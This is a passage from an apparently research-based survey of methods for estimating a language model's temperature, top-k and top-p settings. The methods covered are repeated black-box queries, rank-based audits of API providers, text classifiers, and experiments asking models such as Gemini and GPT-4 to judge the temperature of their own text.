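| GPT-2 | top-k = 60 | 0.65 | 0.659 ± 0.014 |
| GPT-2 | top-p = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.858 ± 0.018 |
| GPT-2 | top-k = 40, top-p = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.910 ± 0.017 |
| GPT-3 | none | 0.70 | 0.701 ± 0.004 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | none | 0.90 | 0.915 ± 0.066 |

All nine GPT-2 estimates reported with cutoffs were too high, by 0.002 to 0.010, but these errors are smaller than the variation between attempts.

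### Counting distinct answers to find k

Under top-k sampling, a prompt can produce at most k different next tokens, however many times one sends it. Naseh and colleagues therefore send each of four prompts repeatedly and count the distinct next tokens. If the four counts agree, the system probably uses top-k as its last cutoff, and the count is k. This step doesn't need the model's probabilities.

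The least likely allowed token has to appear at least once, which can take many queries. A token with a probability of 0.0001 takes 10,000 queries on average to appear, and has a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 50,000. Low temperatures increase the number of queries needed because they make unlikely tokens even rarer.

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of queries by using prompts with many roughly equally likely answers. One prompt was "List of nouns chosen completely randomly:" followed by 16 random nouns, and another did the same with adverbs. Ippolito and colleagues show that if all k allowed answers were equally likely, $2k\ln k$ draws would reveal all of them with a probability of at least $1-1/k$. This is an example of the coupon collector's problem, which is about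 how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The table compares this ideal case with the queries that Naseh and colleagues used, which weren't necessarily the fewest possible.

| k | Naseh and colleagues, T = 1 | Naseh and colleagues, T = 0.8 | Equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 1,500 | 204 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 295 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 491 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 701 |
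| 100 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 921 |

Real prompts don't make every allowed answer equally likely. If the rarest allowed answer is c times less likely than it would be under equal probabilities, the formula becomes $2ck\ln(ck)$. Ippolito and colleagues sent both prompts in batches of 100 until the two counts matched and every answer had appeared at least twice. If this hadn't happened after 3,200 queries per prompt, they stopped and averaged the two counts.

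They tested this on 100 simulated systems for each of four models, with k between 1 and 500. They report average errors in k of 0.9 for GPT-2 XL, 1.1 for Pythia-2.7B, 1.3 for the smallest GPT-2 and 2.3 for BLOOM-3B. These can't be averages of the absolute error, because 20% of the GPT-2 XL estimates were off by more than 5, which alone would give an average of at least 1.2. Perhaps errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A safer measure is the share of estimates within 5 of the true value, which was between 71% and 81% for the four models. The estimates were most accurate for k below 300.

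The same approach can distinguish top-k from top-p. Under top-k, a prompt for an adverb and a prompt for a month should produce the same number of distinct answers. Under top-p, the adverb prompt produces more, because it takes more adverbs than months to reach the same total probability. The two cutoffs are indistinguishable only at extremes such as k = 1 and a very small p, which both give greedy decoding.

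### Estimating p, alone or combined with k

To estimate p, Naseh and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities for the temperature they found, then divide a token's adjusted probability by its observed share. In the three-word example at $T=1$, top-p = 0.85 removes "roof", which raises the share of "mat" from 0.665 to 0.731. Dividing 0.665 by 0.731 gives 0.91, the combined probability of the two surviving words.

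This is higher than the true p of 0.85 because the software stops adding tokens only once their total probability reaches p. The overshoot can be almost as large as the probability of the last token added, so it is small when the prompt has many unlikely continuations. About 5,000 queries to GPT-2 were enough to estimate true values of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90 as 0.750, 0.847 and 0.899. An investigator can also combine prompts, since each gives a range for p. In the example, the surviving words show only that p is above 0.67 and at most 0.91, but another prompt might narrow this to between 0.80 and 0.88.

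If the software applies top-k before top-p, the result of the division changes from prompt to prompt, because the k most likely tokens hold more of the probability after some prompts than after others. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system uses both. They then try different values of k until two prompts give the same result, and use that result to estimate p. Their estimates of k were 28 and 29 when the true value was 30, 35 and 38 when it was 40, and 48 and 49 when it was 50. Their estimates of p were 0.006 to 0.033 too high. The calculation assumes that top-p keeps exactly the same share of probability after both prompts, which is only roughly true and may explain the larger errors.

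Naseh and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on 100 simulated systems with randomly chosen combinations of settings, and it identified every combination correctly. The worst case took about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At OpenAI's prices at the time, that cost between $0.80 for the smallest version of GPT-3 and $40 for the largest.

Ippolito and colleagues estimate p by counting the different answers a system gives to each of two prompts. "She came to visit in the month of" has 13 expected answers (the twelve months and Ramadan), and "The accident occurred on March" has 31. If a prompt produces eight different answers, they add up the eight largest probabilities that a known model gives to the expected answers. They then average the sums for the two prompts to estimate p.

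The accuracy of this method depends heavily on which known model supplies the probabilities. With probabilities from the smallest GPT-2, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true p for 93% of systems running the same model and 88% of those running Pythia, but only 23% of those running GPT-3 Davinci. With probabilities from Davinci, the figures were 51% for Davinci itself and 7% or 8% for every other model.

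Ippolito and colleagues also tried the method on ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023. Four prompts gave estimates of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. The researchers couldn't check this figure because OpenAI hadn't published the settings. They also didn't know ChatGPT's own probabilities, so they used those of the GPT-3 version that best matched its answers.

For one prompt, a request to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers in 115 attempts. Truncation could explain the missing numbers, but so could the model giving them low probabilities. Even without a cutoff, a number with a probability of 1% would have a 31% chance of never appearing in 115 draws. The estimate of 0.81 is therefore best treated as an illustration of the method.

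### What users of newer services can still measure

The calculations for temperature and p need the model's probabilities, which OpenAI's interface used to return for GPT-3. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support these probabilities, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

Without these probabilities, an investigator can compare the system's output at the unknown temperature with its output at a known one, if the system accepts more than one temperature. Suppose two tokens appear in a ratio of 2 to 1 at temperature 1 with all cutoffs turned off. If the ratio is 3 to 1 at the unknown temperature, the formula again gives 0.63. Ippolito and colleagues did something similar for GPT-3, drawing 1,000 samples without truncation to estimate its probabilities.

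Many services no longer allow this. Another forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error stating that GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1. Users who see such an error learn the setting, but those who go through an intermediary may not see one. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, states that temperature, top-p and top-k "will be ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. A user can test whether a setting is ignored by sending a prompt with several plausible continuations many times at each of two values. If the counts of each continuation differ between the two values by no more than chance would explain, the setting probably has no effect.

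### Checking a claimed setting against a reference

An investigator often doesn't need to estimate the settings from scratch. If a company claims to run a certain open model at a temperature of 0.5, the investigator need only test whether its output matches that claim. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with only one query per prompt.

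For each of 100 prompts, an auditor collects one response from the service and 100 from their own copy of the model, which runs with the claimed settings. The auditor scores each response by the average log rank of its tokens, where a token's rank is its position when all possible next tokens are ordered from most to least probable. The auditor then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 scores from the copy, breaking ties at random.

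If the two systems are the same, that position is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. A service running at a higher temperature would choose more low-ranked tokens, and too many of its responses would fall near the top. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that identical systems should fail about 5% of the time.

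Zhu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, using ordinary chat messages and mathematics problems. The reference used a temperature of 0.5 and no top-p cutoff, while the tested system used other values. The test detected changes in temperature and top-p more reliably than two alternatives that used the same number of queries. One alternative compared the characters in the responses, and the other compared the two sets of scores without matching them prompt by prompt.

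Using ordinary messages also makes the test harder for a dishonest provider to evade. The provider could notice thousands of identical requests for a random noun and handle them differently, but it would have trouble picking out 100 messages that look like normal use.

Failing the test shows that the system differs from the reference, but doesn't identify the cause. In other experiments, the test also detected hidden system prompts and models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial hosts, it found a difference in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, which might be due to a different temperature or to many other changes. An investigator confident that the model and prompt were right could repeat the comparison with the reference at several temperatures and keep the temperatures that pass.

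A verifier can run a much stricter check if the provider also reveals the random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random choices. Many programs sample by adding random noise to each logit, in proportion to the temperature, and picking the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues use the seed to reproduce this noise, which lets the verifier predict nearly every token. More than 98% of the tokens matched when the provider and verifier ran the same configuration.

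For Llama 3.1 8B, matching tokens with a shared seed distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method failed when the verifier also had to allow for differences between types of graphics processor, although comparing average surprisal still worked. But average surprisal is easier to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider running a compressed model could adjust the temperature until its average surprisal matched the original model's. Token matching still detected the compression.

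### When repeated answers are misleading

All these methods rely on assumptions about how the service handles a query. Counting works only if each query produces a new draw. If the service stores its first answer and returns it to everyone who sends the same prompt, the output looks like greedy decoding at any temperature. Ippolito and colleagues note that reusing a random seed has the same effect.

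Routing can also look like a cutoff. If a service sends each query at random to one of five servers, each running a different model with greedy decoding, a fixed prompt can produce at most five distinct answers, which looks like top-k = 5. Comparing several prompts may help distinguish the two, because the models will sometimes agree and produce fewer than five distinct answers. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on longer texts might handle such cases better.

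A hidden prompt matters less for counting, as long as it stays the same, but it can make the calculated temperature wrong. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 and counts of 6,000 and 2,000 gave a temperature of 0.63. If a hidden prompt had changed the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20, the same counts would mean a temperature of 1. Naseh and colleagues suggest sending a long passage of the kind the service is designed for, such as a story for a story-writing tool. The hidden prompt then has less influence on the next token, so the base model's probabilities are a reasonable substitute.

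Anything that alters how tokens are drawn causes further errors. Naseh and colleagues replaced 10% of tokens at random as a defence against their own attack, which then estimated true temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as 0.79, 0.92 and 1.07. Watermarks may have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has carried a watermark since November 3, 2026. If a watermark's bias depends only on a secret key and the preceding tokens, it will be the same every time an investigator sends a given prompt. Repeating the prompt then won't average out the bias, but using many different prompts might.

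Software bugs can break the assumption that temperature and cutoffs preserve the tokens' order of likelihood. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented some of the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. If a token that should be the most common never appears while less likely ones do, no combination of temperature, top-k and top-p can explain the counts.

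### Variation at a nominal temperature of zero

The first step of the 2023 procedure assumes that a greedy system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but this isn't always true. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

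Messina and Scotta call the size of this effect the background temperature. They define it as the temperature at which an ideal system, free of such disturbances, would vary as much as the real system does at a nominal temperature of 0, averaged over the real system's operating conditions. No ideal system is available, so they approximate one with small models run locally under stable conditions.

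To measure it for GPT-4.1 nano, they sent each of 200 questions 100 times at temperature 0 and limited the answers to 32 tokens. For each question, they calculated the share of answers identical to the most common one. They then ran the local model at many temperatures to find the one that gave the most similar set of shares. For three other models, they used only the first 30 questions. The table gives the results with each of two local models.

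| Model at nominal temperature 0 | Compared with SmolLM3-3B | Compared with Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values are specific to the models and hosts tested. Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical answers every time, but a service that returned stored answers would have produced the same result. An estimate of 0.05 doesn't rule out a setting of 0.

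### Tuned models rarely choose evenly

The prompts that Ippolito and colleagues used worked because the models they tested spread their probability over many answers. Tuned models often don't, even when asked for a random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random number 200 times at a temperature of 1. It gave 7 in 97% of cases when the range was 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% when the range was 1 to 100. An investigator who expected ten equally likely answers would conclude that the system had a very low temperature or a strict cutoff.

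Changing the settings doesn't solve this. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, it always chose the first. On some tasks of this kind, they found gaps of more than 14 logits between the top two options. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. At $T=1$, the second option would appear about once in 1.2 million queries, so even the two-count formula would be useless with such a prompt.

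Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time while asking Qwen3 models for evenly distributed numbers. Higher temperatures brought the counts somewhat closer to even, but no setting produced an even spread. At temperatures as high as 10, many answers were no longer in the requested format.

Further training seems to cause much of the problem. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a digit from 0 to 9 without letting it reason first, one digit had 66% of the probability and another had 31%. In the base model, every digit had between 5% and 14%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and in every pair the tuned model chose numbers less evenly. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2's choices moved further from the requested proportions at each successive stage of training. Counting distinct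 answers is therefore more promising for base models than for the chat models that most people use.

The language of the prompt can change the apparent cutoff. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly among the integers from −10 to 10 when asked in English, but always gave the same integer when asked in Chinese. Someone counting the answers would infer little or no truncation from the English prompt and greedy decoding from the Chinese one. Claude 4.6 gave a single integer in both languages.

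Investigators can partly avoid the problem by choosing prompts where several next tokens are likely, such as one that stops mid-sentence in a story. The two-count formula works with any two tokens that both appear often enough and have known probabilities, even if those probabilities are unequal.

Hidden reasoning can also mislead an investigator who counts answers. Suppose a model decides on "heads" in 60% of its reasoning texts and "tails" in the other 40%, then reports its decision faithfully. The visible answers will be split 60/40 however low the final token's temperature is, because the variation comes from the hundreds of tokens drawn during the reasoning. The formula can't give the temperature here because it assumes the counts come from a single draw with known probabilities.

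## Judging settings from the wording alone

Someone who has a text but no access to the model can still learn from examples what different settings tend to produce. The usual way is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. An investigator generates many texts under known settings and labels each with its setting. The program trains on most of them, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. The investigator then tests it on the rest and counts the correct predictions. Once trained, the classifier needs only the words of a new text, whereas the likelihood method that Mikhaylovskiy tested needs a model's probabilities for each one.

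### Classifying news articles by top-p and top-k

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) introduced this task in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*. They used Grover, a 2019 model that writes news articles, and about 90,000 real articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each setting, Grover wrote as many articles as there were real ones, starting from the real articles' titles and opening words. They trained several kinds of classifier on 80% of the results, using up to 500 tokens of each article, and kept 10% for the final test.

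The simplest classifier, a "bag of words" model, averaged numerical representations of an article's words, discarding their order. The table compares it with the most accurate classifier for each task.

| Values to tell apart | Chance | Bag of words | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Five values of p, 0.95 to 0.75 | 20% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
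| k = 10, 20, 30 | 33% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| k = 10, 30, 50 | 33% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Five values of k, 10 to 50 | 20% | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Three sizes of Grover | 33% | 43.7% | 43.7% |

(Tay and colleagues list a gain over chance of only 21% for the five values of k, but their own accuracies imply about 102%.)

Values that are further apart are easier to distinguish. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher for five values of p than for three with the same spacing. If the five-way classifier did no better than the three-way one on 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, it must have been right about 66% of the time on 0.80 and 0.75. Lower values of p may leave a clearer trace, but Tay and colleagues don't report accuracy for each value. They also didn't vary the temperature, so their results are evidence only about cutoffs.

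An accuracy of 55% is well above chance but not much use for a single text, especially when some settings are more common than others. Suppose 90% of texts were generated with p = 0.95 and 5% with each of the other two values. Always guessing 0.95 would then be right 90% of the time. If the classifier is right 55% of the time for each value and splits its errors evenly, a text it labels 0.85 has only an 11% chance of having been generated with that setting.

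Having many texts from the same source improves accuracy. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would pick the right value out of three equally common ones about 95% of the time. But texts from one source often share a topic or style, which could bias all 25 guesses toward the same wrong value.

### The trace in word choice

The bag-of-words classifier came within about four points of the best one on every task in the table. Tay and colleagues conclude that the trace lies mostly in which words appear, and much less in their order. This is what one would expect from a cutoff, since it leaves a text with fewer rare words and a larger share of common ones, wherever they fall in the sentence.

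Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-2 for *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). With top-k = 40, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the output. Reaching that share took at least 1,100 tokens in human writing, in text sampled with top-p = 0.96, and in text sampled without a cutoff.

Their results also suggest that word order may matter more than Tay and colleagues found. They trained classifiers to tell GPT-2's text from human text, using passages of 192 tokens. For top-p = 0.96, a bag of words was right 60% of the time, while BERT, a much larger network already trained on a great deal of text, reached 81%. Tay and colleagues trained only small networks from scratch, so a stronger classifier might have detected evidence in the order of Grover's words that theirs missed.

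Grammar seems to carry little information about temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared texts on a broad set of linguistic features in two languages and found no systematic effect of temperature. Texts from the same model clustered together even at different temperatures.

### Different settings with similar results

Even a perfect measurement of word variety wouldn't always identify the setting, because temperature and cutoffs can affect it in the same way. Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, had seven models continue news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction for 256 tokens. They measured diversity as

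$$\mathrm{DIV}=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}$$

where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A text that never repeats even a two-word phrase scores 100%. They also scored each continuation by its average log-probability under a separate model, OPT. The table gives averages over all seven models and three kinds of text.

| Setting | Diversity | Average log-probability |
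|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 34.9% | −1.20 |
| T = 0.7 | 66.1% | −1.70 |
| Top-k = 5 | 65.7% | −1.66 |
| Top-k = 10 | 77.1% | −1.90 |
| Top-k = 50 | 79.9% | −2.23 |
| Top-p = 0.8 | 74.5% | −1.78 |
| T = 0.9 | 88.4% | −2.48 |
| Top-p = 0.95 | 87.6% | −2.21 |
| Human writers | 93.3% | −2.74 |

A temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95 give almost the same diversity, though the log-probabilities differ. A temperature of 0.7 and a top-k of 5 give similar diversity and similar log-probabilities, so a classifier would need another clue to tell them apart, such as the occasional rare word that a temperature of 0.7 allows and a top-k of 5 doesn't.

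Diversity rises by less than 3 points between top-k = 10 and top-k = 50, but by 13 between top-p = 0.8 and 0.95. This may partly explain why Tay and colleagues' classifiers did worse on five values of k than on five values of p.

### Recent studies of detection

No one seems to have published a classifier that predicts temperature or truncation for the models of 2025 and 2026. One could be built from the 2.2 million continuations that Garces Arias and colleagues generated under known settings and released. Recent studies mostly test detectors that classify a text as written by a person or a machine, varying the settings to see whether the detectors still work.

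Some studies report that settings affect the wording of the text. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) covers 37 sampling configurations and reports distinct signatures in token entropy and the use of rare words.

In other studies, the settings make little difference to detection. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write 1,000 documents at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 from the same prompts. A classifier separated them from human writing with accuracies of 82.2%, 80.7% and 79.5%. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, the AUROC for detecting text made with beam search stayed between 0.995 and 0.997 as the number of candidates rose from 3 to 50. A detector's score is therefore a poor guide to the setting. A classifier trained to predict the settings themselves could still work, because features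 that differ between temperatures may be of little use for telling machine text from human text.

Ippolito and colleagues' detectors were much more sensitive to the setting. A detector trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on other top-k text, but only 44% of the time on text sampled without a cutoff, where guessing would give 50%. It had evidently learned to treat the traces of top-k sampling as signs of machine writing.

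### Comparing several answers to one prompt

A reader with several answers to the same prompt can also estimate temperature from their similarity, since a higher temperature should make the answers less alike. s1m0n38 proposes this method in *llm-thermometer*, a small open-source project released in March 2025. The software collects answers to one prompt, such as 32 answers to "What will technology look like in 2050?", and uses an embedding model to turn each into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the project's description, s1m0n38 answers "Probably yes" to whether temperature can be estimated this way, but gives no accuracy figures.

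Converting a similarity score into a temperature requires a calibration curve, which gives the typical similarity at each known temperature. Messina and Scotta used such a curve for the share of identical answers to estimate background temperatures. They measured the mismatch between GPT-4.1 nano and SmolLM3-3B by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The distance was smallest, at 0.12, for a temperature of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for 0.04 and 0.21 for 0.06.

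The estimate looks precise to about 0.01, but changing the reference model moved it by much more. Identical answers are informative only at low temperatures, because at $T=1$ most of SmolLM3-3B's answers were already unique. Similarity of meaning might remain useful at higher temperatures, since two answers can make the same points in different words.

A single story is hard to place on such a scale. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) compared stories written at seven temperatures with the story that greedy decoding produced. The similarity scores for the different temperatures overlapped heavily.

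The prompt also affects how much the answers vary. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked models to "Write a metaphor involving time". At the default temperature, the models kept comparing time to a river. The researchers then asked for different creative elements, such as tone, genre or theme, and the area the answers covered on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings grew by a factor of 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A reader who didn't know about the new instructions could easily mistake the extra variety for the effect of a higher temperature.

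A calibration curve from a base model will underestimate the temperature of a more repetitive tuned model. For example, if the tuned model writes about rivers at $T=1$, the curve will give a temperature below 1. When a question has one correct answer, the answers may hardly vary in meaning at any temperature.

The method also assumes that every answer came from the same settings. Ippolito and colleagues warned in their 2023 study of querying that a service might use different settings for different prompts, or test different settings on some users.

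### What human readers notice

No published study seems to have asked people to name the temperature or cutoff used to generate a text. The closest evidence is a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues, who asked people whether a human or a machine had written each passage. Paid online workers did no better than chance, but university students who had first worked through ten examples together did better, as the table shows for passages of 192 tokens.

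| How GPT-2 produced the text | Students | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Top-p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| No cutoff | 71% | 79% |

There were only 50 machine-written passages for each setting, so the gap between the last two rows for students may be chance. The students did worst on top-k text, where BERT did best. Ippolito and colleagues explain that people notice contradictions and odd phrases, which come from unlikely tokens, but don't notice when a text uses common words slightly too often.

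Readers might recognise a high temperature with a loose cutoff from the mistakes in the text, but they would probably miss a strict cutoff because the text would just seem well written. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-2 at ordinary temperatures, so readers also have less to notice.

Readers' impressions of creativity don't help much either. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, 36 people rated the novelty and coherence of stories without knowing that the temperature varied, and temperature had only a small effect on their ratings. Language models can also look for these traces, and later sections compare their judgments of their own text and of each other's.

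### Separating the setting from the prompt and the model

A classifier that works well on one set of texts can fail on another, because a new prompt can change the words as much as a new setting does. In the three-word example, "roof" has a probability of 9% at $T=1$, and doubling the temperature raises it to 19%. If a different prompt raised the logit of "roof" from 0 to 1, its probability would be 21%, still at $T=1$. A classifier that relied on the frequency of "roof" would overestimate the temperature.

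A change of model can presumably also distort an estimate of the temperature, since a change of temperature can make the model harder to identify. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) tested classifiers that identify which model wrote a text, and found that raising the temperature reduced the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 27% for one classifier and 19% for another.

To check that a classifier has learned the setting, the investigator should run every prompt at every setting. If all the poems came from $T=1$ and all the code from $T=0.2$, a classifier could get a perfect score just by telling poems from code. All the texts from one prompt should also go into the same set, either training or test, so that the test uses only prompts absent from training.

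Tay and colleagues generated a full set of articles at every setting, but they don't say whether they kept versions of the same article together when they split the data into training and test sets. Separating the versions probably didn't inflate their accuracy, because a classifier that memorised an article's topic would associate it with the settings of the training versions, and the test version has a different setting. A more serious limit is that all the articles imitated the same two news outlets, so the results are weak evidence about emails or stories.

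Other accidental clues can make a classifier look better than it is. When GPT-2 writes with top-k = 40 and no prompt, its first token is always one of the same 40. Ippolito and colleagues' detector could identify such text with about 90% accuracy from just two tokens. Giving GPT-2 a single word to start from cut the accuracy to about 65%. Length is another clue, because at high temperature some models keep writing until they reach the length limit. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens removes this clue.

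Someone who wants to use the classifier on unfamiliar text should also test it on models and kinds of writing that were not in its training data. Another useful test is to run two very different sets of prompts at the same setting. If the classifier assigns different temperatures to the two sets of outputs, it is responding to the prompts.

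## Asking a model which temperature produced its text

Training data contain many descriptions of how temperature affects text, so an experimenter can ask a language model about the setting instead of training a classifier. The simplest way is to ask the model what its current temperature is. The experimenter can also have the model write something and then judge whether its temperature was high or low, or ask it to guess a number. Another option is to show the model two texts and ask which was generated at the higher temperature.

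These requests give the model different amounts of evidence. When a request contains only the question, the model's reply is the only text that depends on the setting, and the model has written very little of it by the time it has to answer.

### From a bare question to a sentence about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan tried the first two approaches in late 2024 with Gemini Pro 1.0, which accepted temperatures from 0 to 2. They chose it over the newer Gemini Pro 1.5 because the older model's output varied more with temperature, which makes the task easier. They asked for "high" or "low" instead of a number because the allowed range differs between providers, and used 1.5 as the high setting and 0.5 as the low one.

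The first prompt, run at the default temperature of 1, was "Estimate your LLM sampling temperature". Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. These replies don't show whether the text carried a trace of the temperature, because they weren't based on the text.

The second prompt told Gemini that it was a language model with a temperature parameter and asked whether the current value was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini listed the usual signs of each and answered "relatively low", saying that its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. The answer was right, but the prompt had asked for no other text, so Gemini could only have based it on the reply it was writing. At 1.5, Gemini rambled about "shadow parameters" and never gave an estimate.

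For the third prompt, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low, judging by that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. The table shows some of the results.

| Temperature | Gemini's sentence | Final word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth. | LOW |
| 1.5 | Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents. | HIGH |
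| 1.5 | Generous elephants share in serving teapot beverages. | HIGH |
| 1.5 | Elephants amble through the African landscape with remarkable showmanship. | HIGH |
| 1.5 | All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome. | LOW |

Comșa and Shanahan print eleven replies to this prompt at temperature 1.5, of which nine end in HIGH and two in LOW. They chose the replies as illustrations and deliberately included the two errors, so 82% is not an estimate of Gemini's accuracy. They state that their goals are conceptual and that measuring accuracy would take a more rigorous study. They were interested in whether such a report could count as a minimal form of introspection.

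The reasons Gemini gave don't always support its answer. One sentence generated at temperature 1.5 ran several words together and contained the non-word "mabgontaba". Gemini's explanation described the sentence as specific and understandable, which would suggest a low temperature, but its final answer was HIGH.

In another reply, the model wrote a plain sentence about mother elephants protecting the herd's babies, then a paragraph that soon stopped making sense, and again ended with HIGH. The garbled paragraph may have influenced that answer more than the sentence did, because it is longer, comes from the same sampler, and is part of the model's input when it produces the final word. To test what the model can infer from the sentence alone, an experimenter should ask for the judgement in a separate request that contains only the sentence.

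### Guessing a number for a whole story

Lovre, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran an earlier experiment that did measure accuracy, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. Lovre had the model write a story at a random temperature between 0.5 and 1.5, then asked it to guess the temperature. Lovre always sampled the guess at a temperature of 1. Lovre didn't explain the term "temperature", but GPT-4 defined it correctly when asked.

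Over 200 stories, the correlation between the guesses and the true temperatures was about 0.62, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.70 given the sample size. The guesses clearly contained some information, but they weren't precise. Always guessing 1.0 would give a root-mean-square error of 0.29. Guesses with a correlation of 0.62 would still have an error of 0.23, even after the best linear correction.

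Lovre also compared the stories in pairs. The story with the higher temperature got the higher guess in 73% of pairs, counting equal guesses as half right. This rose to 83% for pairs whose temperatures differed by more than 0.3. About half of random pairs in this range differ by that much, so the figure for closer pairs must have been about 63%, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

Some of this success probably came from recognizing garbled stories. Lovre left out temperatures above 1.5 because GPT-4 lost coherence so often there that the task would have been too easy, and some stories just below that limit were probably garbled too. If every story above 1.35 were garbled, a reader who could tell only whether a story was garbled could give one number to the garbled stories and another to the rest, and get the same correlation of 0.62. But that reader would put only 63% of pairs in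 the right order, compared with GPT-4's 73%, so GPT-4 could probably order some of the coherent stories as well.

Lovre wanted to compare GPT-4 with human readers but never did. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could extract some information about the temperature from its stories, but not that it could do this better than another reader.

### Why a story is better evidence than a sentence

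Measurements by Karvonen and colleagues imply that an auditor who has the model's probabilities can estimate the temperature from 200 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's text with an uncertainty of about 0.06. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the length, it would be about 0.27 for a ten-token sentence and 0.04 for a 400-token story. A model that judges the wording without calculating probabilities will presumably do worse.

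A plain sentence may also contain hardly any words that a different temperature would be likely to change. Once a model has written "Elephants are the largest land", the next word is almost certain to be "animals" at any ordinary temperature.

Readers who rely on obvious mistakes also need a long text. If a high temperature produced an obviously odd token at one position in 50, a ten-token sentence would contain one only 18% of the time, while a 300-token story would almost always contain one. The elephant prompt therefore makes the task hard for any reader, and a model that fails on it might still succeed with a page of text.

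### Changing the style without changing the temperature

In Comșa and Shanahan's examples, the sentences generated at temperature 1.5 were usually more fanciful than those at 0.5, so the model could have been judging the temperature or just the style. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, separated the two by asking for a particular style. Their versions of the elephant prompt requested a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*).

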